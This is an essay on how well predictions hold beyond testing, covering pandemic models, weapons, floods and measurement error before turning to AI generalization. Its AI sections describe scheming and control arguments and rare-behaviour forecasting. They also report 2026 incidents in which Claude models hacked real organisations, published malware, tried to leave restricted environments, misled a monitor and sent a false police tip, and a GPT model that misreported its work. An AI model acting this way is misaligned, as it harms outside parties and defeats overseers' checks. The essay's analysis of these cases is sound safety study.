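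Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, had to separate errors in the assumptions from errors in the models. They dropped all weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant, on average 22 weeks into a projection. From the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest to what happened, which left 31% of all scenario-weeks. The approach resembles correcting old climate projections for actual emissions, but it is cruder because even the closest scenario could be some way from what happened.

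In those weeks, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained about 79% of outcomes, compared with about 41% for a typical single model. Part of the difference comes from how the hub combined the teams' projections. Suppose one model projects 100 to 200 deaths and another 400 to 500. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 250 to 350, which is unlikely under either model. The hub instead averaged the probabilities, after trimming the extremes, so the combined projection kept both possibilities.

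The ensemble's errors were 39–58% smaller than those of a forecast that assumed no change, depending on the outcome. They were 41–104% larger than those of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which could use more recent data. The ensemble correctly identified whether numbers were rising, falling or flat 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses, but it identified only 24% of the increases.

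Correct assumptions did not guarantee good projections. Two rounds included realistic values for how easily the Delta variant spread, yet missed the timing and size of its wave. Protection from vaccines faded faster than expected, and people had changed their behaviour in early summer, when there were few cases. The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better, helped by early data from South Africa, where the variant had already spread. In 43% of comparisons, the scenarios closest to reality did not score best, so some projections must have been accurate despite wrong assumptions.

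Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of the 28 uncertain factors against data. For 14 of those 19, the true value lay between the assumed values. They lacked the data to check assumptions about restrictions on daily life, which are the ones a projection is most likely to change. They suggested rerunning the models with what is now known about each period, which would show more clearly how much of the error came from the models.

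### Preparing for the next outbreak

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) found that models and groups of experts predicted the spread about equally well, and that no individual expert consistently beat the models. Health officials therefore have reason to use models when experts are busy with the outbreak, but little reason to overrule a well-chosen group of experts.

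The CDC has since created a Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics and a national network of modelling groups. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (2025), written by members of that network, urges health departments to distinguish forecasts from scenarios before using either.

Speed may be easier to improve than accuracy. The Forecast Hub opened after Report 9 appeared and lockdowns began, and the Scenario Modeling Hub opened eight months later. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (2025) describes shared software for collecting, combining and scoring forecasts. The first hub could probably have started sooner with this software. In a survey the paper cites, 45 of 50 US states and territories expected predictive modelling to be useful in their next public health emergency.

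## How much confidence such predictions deserve

These fields differ as much in how often they can check predictions against outcomes as in how hard the predictions are to make. Epidemic forecasters often learn within weeks how wrong they were, but designers of nuclear waste repositories will not live to find out.

| Field | Why nobody can run the test | What the prediction rests on | Independent check | When reality supplied a test |
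|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Policy forbids explosions | Old test data, codes, experiments on parts | Inspection of old warheads | None since 1992. Earlier, the W52 went into service after untested changes and gave a fraction of its yield |
| Laser fusion | No laser was powerful enough until 2009 | Codes, results from a smaller laser | Shots with complete targets | About ten times short in 2012, ignition ten years later |
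| Climate | Only one Earth, and slow change | Conservation laws, calibrated cloud formulas | Past climates | Most old projections of average temperature held up. Abrupt change remains untested |
| Earthquakes and buildings | Rare events | Fault histories, recordings from other places | Standing rocks, tsunami deposits, shaking tables | Tohoku exceeded the assumed maximum. Most modern buildings in Christchurch stood |
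| Floods | Rare events | Curves fitted to short records | Traces of old floods, simulated weather | Venezuela had rain in 1999 with an estimated return period of 17.6 million years |
| Nuclear waste | Far too slow | Physics and chemistry of the barriers | Natural analogues | Salt tunnels closed three to six times faster than predicted. The long-term result is unknown |
| Pandemics | The test would cause the harm | Early case counts, past outbreaks, contact models | Forecasts scored every week | Combined forecasts beat "no change" a few weeks ahead. An Ebola projection for Liberia was 28 times too high |

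For weapons and waste, the decisive test has not happened, so the lack of failures is not evidence of good prediction. Elsewhere, events have often tested only the easier part of the problem, such as average temperature rather than the collapse of an ice sheet. The last column also over-represents surprises, because people study a flood more closely than the years in which a sea wall held.

### Where predictions held and where they broke

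Early projections of global warming did well because they relied mostly on the planet's energy budget, whose physics was settled long before. The designers of the fusion laser also knew much of the basic physics and had tested parts of the problem on a smaller machine, but they lacked evidence that did not depend on their simulation codes. Even their safety margin, an apparent reserve of laser energy, came from those codes, so it disappeared when the codes turned out to be wrong.

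The hazard estimate for Christchurch was also wrong, but most modern buildings stayed standing because capacity design does not rely on knowing how hard the ground will shake. A safety margin protects against an error only if the same error has not also made the margin look larger than it is.

Testing parts separately helps, but it can miss what happens when they work together. The W80 warhead passed its non-nuclear experiments at low temperature, then failed a nuclear test at low temperature. Having time to correct mistakes does not make the first prediction more accurate, but it makes an inaccurate one much less harmful. Livermore had ten years to fix its fusion targets, while the people behind the sea walls at Tohoku had less than an hour to react.

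Many of the failures came from a mechanism the model left out, such as the membrane that scarred the fusion capsules or the change in behaviour that slowed Ebola in Liberia. Often somebody had already noticed the danger. Scientists had worried about the membrane for years, and geologists had found the deposits of the great tsunami of 869. These warnings make the failures look more avoidable than they were, because there may have been several warnings that proved wrong for every one that proved right.

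At Tohoku and in Venezuela, analysts treated a short record as if it covered everything that could happen. In other cases, several apparent safeguards shared the same flaw. Seven warhead designs had the same unexpected sensitivity to ageing, and most COVID-19 models predicted too few deaths whenever deaths were rising.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to include such failures in an estimate of risk. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe *X*, the result is really the probability of *X* if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Call that condition *A*, and its opposite, that the argument is flawed, ¬*A*. The full probability is

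*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) *P*(¬*A*)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

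The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. If the report had said 10%, the same possibility of a flaw would have changed the answer by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. The correction matters for very small probabilities, such as the threshold of one in 100 million a year below which analysts at Yucca Mountain may ignore a hazard. It matters most when a model implies that an event is impossible. The curve fitted to past temperatures in the Pacific Northwest implied this about the heat of June 2021, so the first term was zero and all the risk was in the second.

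The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying. Few such errors would make a dangerous machine appear safe. Counting them all raises the chance of a flaw but lowers the average danger of one, so estimates of the two must cover the same kinds of flaw.

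### Where does the risk under a flawed argument come from?

In the example, the one-in-a-thousand risk if the argument is flawed was an assumption, and the total risk depends heavily on it. The total would be about one in 10,000 if that figure were one in ten, but only two in a billion if it were one in a million. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate and that people have very little idea what value to give it.

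Analysts can sometimes calculate how much confidence a prediction deserves. If they can name the rival models, they can work out the risk under each and average the results, as with the three curves for the imaginary sea wall. If they cannot name a rival, they may still be able to use the record. By the rule of three, a level that the sea has not reached in 65 years has a yearly probability of at most about 4.5%, provided the years are independent and alike. This bound does not depend on the fitted curve being right.

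A new kind of machine has no such record. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that its collisions might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space, and the Moon and the stars have survived. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

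After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be left to observe it. They corrected for this and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Experts had missed a mistake in an important safety argument, but if the correction is right, the mistake made no difference to safety. The case supports the view that such an argument is fairly likely to contain a flaw, but that disaster is unlikely even if it does.

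A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's estimate, but there is very little room below one in a billion and a great deal above it. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for pencils but is less helpful for a new technology with a proposed mechanism whose plausibility nobody can judge.

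They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million brings the total to about one in ten million. Their result is robust to doubts about the formula, but the assumed one in a thousand is still open to doubt.

More decimal places in the original calculation do not make a prediction more trustworthy, because no human argument is reliable enough for the difference between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰ to mean anything. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

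The written analysis gave three arguments in place of such a number, which was more useful. First, any black holes would decay at once. Second, if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones in nature. Third, if that reasoning also failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all of them, the chance that every argument fails is at least that high, however many similar arguments physicists add.

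### Castle Bravo and its explanation

Ord and colleagues' most dramatic example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States conducted at Bikini, in the Pacific, on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

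The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that the designers had neglected lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel. Fast neutrons can split lithium-7 and produce tritium, which then takes part in fusion. This explanation was plausible because Los Alamos did raise its estimate of the rate of tritium production from this reaction more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

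Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that the lithium-7 explanation is false. When Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. They asked Livermore to check, and its codes gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other error, perhaps in how the bomb's materials behaved under pressure, but few documents from the time explain how the designers resolved the discrepancy, and the real cause may never be known. The two laboratories' codes could share a mistake, but it would have to be large for the lithium-7 explanation to be right.

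For seventy years, people knew that the Bravo prediction had failed but believed a wrong explanation for it. Designers who added only the missing reaction could have believed that they had fixed their model while the real error was still in it. The fusion simulations that matched a failed shot after the fact carry the same risk. Bravo is still a valid example of model failure in Ord and colleagues' paper, and their mistaken account of it also gives their thesis some minor support.

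### Error bars that were too narrow

Physical constants provide a longer record than bombs, because physicists publish an error bar with each measurement and others then measure the same constant again. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, a reprint of a 1986 paper) examined how accurate those error bars had been. According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98% intervals, where 2% should have. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

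A much larger comparison, *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), gave similar results. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined standard uncertainty, √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²), and counted how often the ratio was large.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 3 uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
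| Expected for a normal distribution | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medicine | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 14% | 7.8% |
| Same sample sent to several laboratories | 23% | 12% |

These errors resemble the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution more than the normal one. If a warhead's uncertainties have such tails, a margin that looks large can leave a substantial chance of failure. The true tails may be even heavier, since physics results published close together agree better than results published years apart. This is probably because physicists share methods or hesitate to publish outliers.

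Error bars are not always too narrow. *Not Normal* also reports that large disagreements were much rarer when six experienced national laboratories measured physical standards such as mass and length. The same laboratories did no better than others at chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon, so their skill at judging uncertainty did not carry over.

One remedy is to widen new error bars by as much as the old ones proved too narrow. López-Corredoira (2022), in *Hubble tensions*, did this for the expansion rate of the universe. Of 163 measurements, 11.7% were more than three standard errors from the average. Given that record, a discrepancy of 4.4 standard errors between two methods is only as surprising as one of 2.1 would normally be, with a probability of about 1 in 28. Shlyakhter (1994) proposed a similar correction for risk assessments, based on past errors in physics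 and in projections of population and energy. Such a correction requires a record of earlier predictions on similar problems, which is very short for a repository or an untested warhead design.

Experts who estimate uncertainty by judgement do worse than instruments. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey in which 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians, gave ranges meant to have a 75% chance of containing each of four COVID-19 outcomes at the end of the year. Depending on the question, between 36% and 57% of the ranges contained the outcome. The experts' median forecast of British deaths was 30,000, and the official count was 75,346. Members of the public who were good with numbers did much worse, with between 10% and 27% of their ranges containing the outcome.

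Overconfidence also depends on how far ahead people look. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) analyses forty years of American economic forecasts. In forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times as large as the forecasters' stated variances, so the stated standard deviations were too small by a factor of about 1.4 to 2. In forecasts less than a year ahead, the same people tended to overstate their uncertainty. The statistical evidence for long-range overconfidence is firm only for output growth, not for inflation. Still, the result is discouraging for predictions that nobody can check for decades.

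Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for testing their predictions. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied 40 panels whose members had answered questions with known answers, and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. The experts' errors were correlated, so a larger panel added less information than its size suggested. The method of combining their answers mattered far more. In a related set of 49 panels, averaging everyone's best guess gave a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value, because of a few enormous misses. Combining the experts' full probability distributions and taking the median reduced the mean error to 3.8 times the true value, and giving more weight to experts who had done well on the questions with known answers reduced it to 2.2 times.

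Weighting predictions by past accuracy assumes that skill on questions with known answers carries over to the question that matters. In 2022, 169 experts and proven forecasters predicted both short-term events and the chance of global catastrophes by 2100. With 38 of the short-term questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their views on the long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or slow trends that continued, so they were a weak test of the ability to foresee something new.

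## How far AI behaviour can be predicted beyond its tests

AI developers can test their products far more often than anyone can test a warhead or a sea wall. They can ask a language model (a program trained on text to predict what comes next) a million questions and check every answer before they release it. But they cannot safely test how an AI would behave if it were able to do irreversible harm.

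### The town and the army

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the problem in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on their book's website. Developers have to align an AI, which means getting it to want what they intend, before it is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist correction. The alignment then has to hold once the AI has options it never had in any test.

They compare this with choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country. Good behaviour in a trial as mock dictator of a town would reveal little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople would be watching and could throw him out.

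Developers might try to trick an AI into believing that it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick is not the one that matters, and that being told about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. Developers might also try to read the AI's internal states. To apply what they learned, they would need a theory of how those states change as the AI becomes more capable or designs its successors, and nobody could have tested that theory in the conditions that matter. Newtonian mechanics, for example, passed a huge number of tests but fails near the speed of light. One of the few early hints that it could fail was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

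The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the same problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He thinks it might not be so difficult on its own. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though his friend has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. An AI needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every one that anyone can imagine.

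People trust friends not to kill them partly because many others have had the chance to kill a friend and very few did. There is no such experience with AI systems that could take over a country. The Moon landing also had better preparation, since the Apollo 10 crew had rehearsed nearly everything except the landing itself.

Carlsmith gives five reasons why AI is a harder case. Testers may be unable to tell whether an AI's answer is honest or its work is sound. Even when they can tell, they may fail to train the behaviour they want. They cannot test some situations, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. The AI may deliberately mislead them, and its internal workings are hard to understand. He adds that fewer tests are safe as AI improves, because a system that is very good at manipulation could be dangerous even to talk to.

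### Each generation as evidence about the next

The best reply is that AI improves in steps. Developers release a model, see what goes wrong and correct it in the next one, which is only somewhat more capable. If each generation resembles the last, developers never have to predict how an all-powerful system will behave from tests of a harmless one. Carlsmith accepts part of this. He thinks that if an AI turns down its first real opportunity to do catastrophic harm, this is meaningful evidence that the developers' methods work, and the AI can then help to make its successors safe. He also doubts that every flaw leads to disaster, since an AI that has learned to cheat on its tasks might still not have the goal of taking over the world.

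But a small increase in an AI's capability can greatly increase what it can get away with. Suppose one AI behaves well because it shares its developers' aims, and another because they would catch and punish it if it didn't. Successive generations of both would pass the same tests until the second could escape punishment. The developers might not know beforehand which generation that would be.

How well this answer works depends on the kind of failure. A careless AI is likely to be careless even when little is at stake, so developers can get a warning from its predecessors, but they may get none if an AI is waiting for an opportunity. The answer also relies on developers having time to learn from each step, which depends on how well they can predict the next one.

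### A smooth curve for training loss

The most dependable predictions in AI concern training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each word or part of a word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. It falls smoothly as developers use more computing power *C* for training:

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *kC*^(−α)

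*L*₀ is the loss that would remain however much computing power developers used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate *L*₀, *k* and α from small training runs, then use this scaling law to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. If α is 0.05, for example, using a thousand times as much computing power reduces the part of the loss above *L*₀ by 29%.

The loss is an average, so it does not show which abilities will appear. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task only 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. Steady progress on the steps then looks like a sudden new ability, unless someone measures the steps separately.

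A model's loss reveals even less about its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by rewarding some kinds of behaviour. They could train one version to refuse dangerous requests and another to help with them, starting from the same model with the same loss.

### Forecasts of ability that were too slow

People have also tried to forecast abilities directly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had expected faster progress than most but still underestimated it on two tests of mathematics and programming.

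| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
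| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had assumed a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and had also underestimated how quickly low scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who adds two points per period expects 10% after three more periods, but the score reaches 32% if it keeps doubling.

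After Todd corrected both mistakes, the forecasts became more accurate, and three of the five formal ones fell within the stated range. So people can improve at forecasting with quick feedback. But underestimating capability is the more dangerous error for the argument about steps, because developers would reach the critical regime sooner than planned, with fewer generations to learn from.

### Estimating rare failures from a small test

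A model with millions of users may receive billions of queries a day. By the rule of three, a thousand test queries without a failure are still consistent with up to three million failures per billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each query that does not fail.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the elicitation probability, *p*. For a particular harmful sentence, they can calculate *p* without repeating the query, because the model gives a probability for every possible next word.

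They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score higher than ψ. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate rare floods, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share lies close to a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Since higher scores are rarer, *a* is negative. The worst of *n* queries should score about as high as the level that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* = 1/*n* gives that level:

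*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Converting the score back gives a probability of exp(−*e*^(−*Q*(*n*))). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same fraction. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the worst query has one in 10,000. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 raises the base-10 logarithm from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds.

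| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A very small risk per query can also become a large risk over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

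To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

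Jones and colleagues also tried to forecast whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. They asked the model multiple-choice questions while varying the standing instructions a business might give it. When none of the instructions in the small test made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option, their forecast of the highest probability of that choice was off by 14 percentage points on average. They caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

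The method resembles Wemelsfelder's line through the tides at Hook of Holland, but AI researchers can generate the 90,000 queries and check whether the results fall on the line. Dutch engineers would have had to wait thousands of years to do the same. However, Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude.

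The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use. But queries in use change, because attackers try new ones when the old ones fail and customers find new uses for a more capable model. A safe test also cannot include a real opportunity to take over, so the method cannot estimate how often an AI would use one.

### When Claude treated the internet as a simulation

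In 2026 Anthropic found out by accident how some of its Claude models behave outside a test. Before it releases a model, Anthropic runs hacking exercises in which the model must break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information. In several exercises from an outside partner, the instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, and four Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the incorrect instructions to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

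In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view. Investigators restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing with its task. Earlier tests had revealed milder forms of this behaviour, but Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity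 was present". The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and the first three incidents it found came from six of those runs. When Anthropic simulated a situation like that of Mythos 5, with an automated auditor trying to provoke bad behaviour, the model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. A very low average failure rate can hide conditions in which failure is common, as with the car tested mostly in good weather.

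Anthropic tested eight models in this simulation and in another that checked whether they would try to escape a restricted environment while doing ordinary software work.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
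| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Nobody who knew only the results for the four older models would have predicted 82% for Mythos 5 or 12% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact ranking, but the older models were still a poor guide to Mythos 5, even though recklessness is the kind of failure that should be easiest to see in earlier generations.

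Part of the reason is probably that Anthropic left some tasks out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5. These tasks rewarded a model for stopping when something legitimately blocked it, but they seemed to make it lazy. In safety tests at the time, Anthropic found only a small deterioration, within the usual variation between training runs. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, adding more such tasks partway through training lowered the average score for biased reasoning from 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Developers can therefore influence this disposition, even though they did not foresee how bad it would be.

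The 82% is harder to apply to real use. In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it wrote that the people or organisations it dealt with were not genuine. The environment was in fact a simulation. The newer models also did severe harm only after writing that the environment was fake. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how often the models would do harm on real systems, although Mythos 5 had also concluded that the real internet was simulated.

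Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the opposite case, an AI that behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Anthropic also thinks that models may come to do this. If a model's conclusions about its situation can make it behave either better or worse, developers do not even know the direction of the error in their tests. They cannot correct this error by giving some test tasks more weight, as they could with snow, because it affects every task that the model recognises as a test.

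The same reasoning also misled a safeguard, another AI model that Anthropic uses to search records for dangerous behaviour. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, but about half when investigators removed Mythos 5's written reasoning. Three other safeguards would have caught the incident, so not every safeguard had the same weakness.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases that came to light in October. For example, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data access. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic judged that these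 cases were much less severe than the earlier ones and had minimal real-world impact.

After four workarounds by Claude, Anthropic cut off web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. This makes the tests safer but less like real use, since many customers' models have web access. Carlsmith's point about safe tests becoming scarcer already applies to models well short of the critical regime.

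### The model that OpenAI shelved

Tests can also stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model could complete harder tasks without help than the company's previous models could. But Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission.

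OpenAI's tests revealed a deterioration that nobody could have inferred from GPT-6.1 Astra's greater ability. But the results do not show how accurately such tests predict behaviour in use, because the public never used the model and nobody can compare them with what it would have done for customers. Developers who release only models that pass can discover that a pass was mistaken, but they seldom learn whether a model that failed would have behaved well in use.

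### Is a theory of neural networks possible?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with a strong predictive theory sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes, but they think there is no such theory for AI. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that nobody can ever have a workable theory of a large neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI.

Worden imagines a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even after the machine passes 120 tests, any untested entry could be wrong. With an ordinary calculator, the tests support a simple theory of how it multiplies, and that theory covers every untested pair of numbers. Worden thinks a neural network is like the table, because a full description of it would list billions of numbers, the strengths of the connections between its units. The only way to find out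 what it does with a new input would be to run it, so passing a test would be no evidence about any other case.

The last step of Worden's argument is too strong. If testers choose the 120 multiplications at random from those people will need, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 2.5%, however the machine works. Jones and colleagues used a simple formula to extrapolate further, often successfully. Worden's argument is stronger when use differs from the tests, because neither calculation applies there.

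A system with billions of parts can follow simple laws. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet physicists can predict its pressure without following any of them. Scaling laws are regularities of this kind, and researchers are trying to derive them from theories of learning. So far, these laws predict averages like the loss much better than they predict what a particular model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

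Interpretability researchers try instead to work out what happens inside a network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It used trigonometry, in a way that works for any pair of numbers, rather than a stored table. So there is a theory of at least one small network of the kind that Worden considers impossible for large ones.

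Nobody has done the same for a whole language model. In the Mythos 5 investigation, Anthropic had the model, a complete record of its actions and access to its internal activity, but the interpretability analysis only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements about being in a simulation might be inconsistent with its internal state or overstate its confidence.

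## What a predictive science of AI would require

Anthropic could replay Mythos 5's behaviour as often as it liked and still could not fully explain it. To predict how such systems behave beyond their tests, developers would need a science that does not yet exist. The experience of the older fields suggests seven requirements for it:

1. a measurable quantity with a threshold for failure, so that people can state a margin
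2. a theory of how training produces dispositions, precise enough to be wrong
3. mechanisms that researchers can examine separately
4. predictions that developers register before each new model and score afterwards
5. evidence that does not come from behavioural tests
6. designs that fail safely when the prediction is wrong
7. independent assessors with the authority to refuse

### A quantity and a threshold

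Weapons designers can compare margins with uncertainties because they know which quantities must stay above which thresholds. One of the closest equivalents in AI is a safety case Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It deals with scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming AI could cause severe harm only if it matched the stealth of the most skilled humans and had at least basic awareness of its own situation. Gemini fell short in DeepMind's tests.

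Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and four colleagues examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and doubted the threshold. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The update got past ordinary controls without any stealth. If an AI could do as much damage with one change, the threshold is lower than DeepMind assumed and the margin may not exist. But the outage was an accident, so it doesn't show how easily a scheming AI could get such a change accepted.

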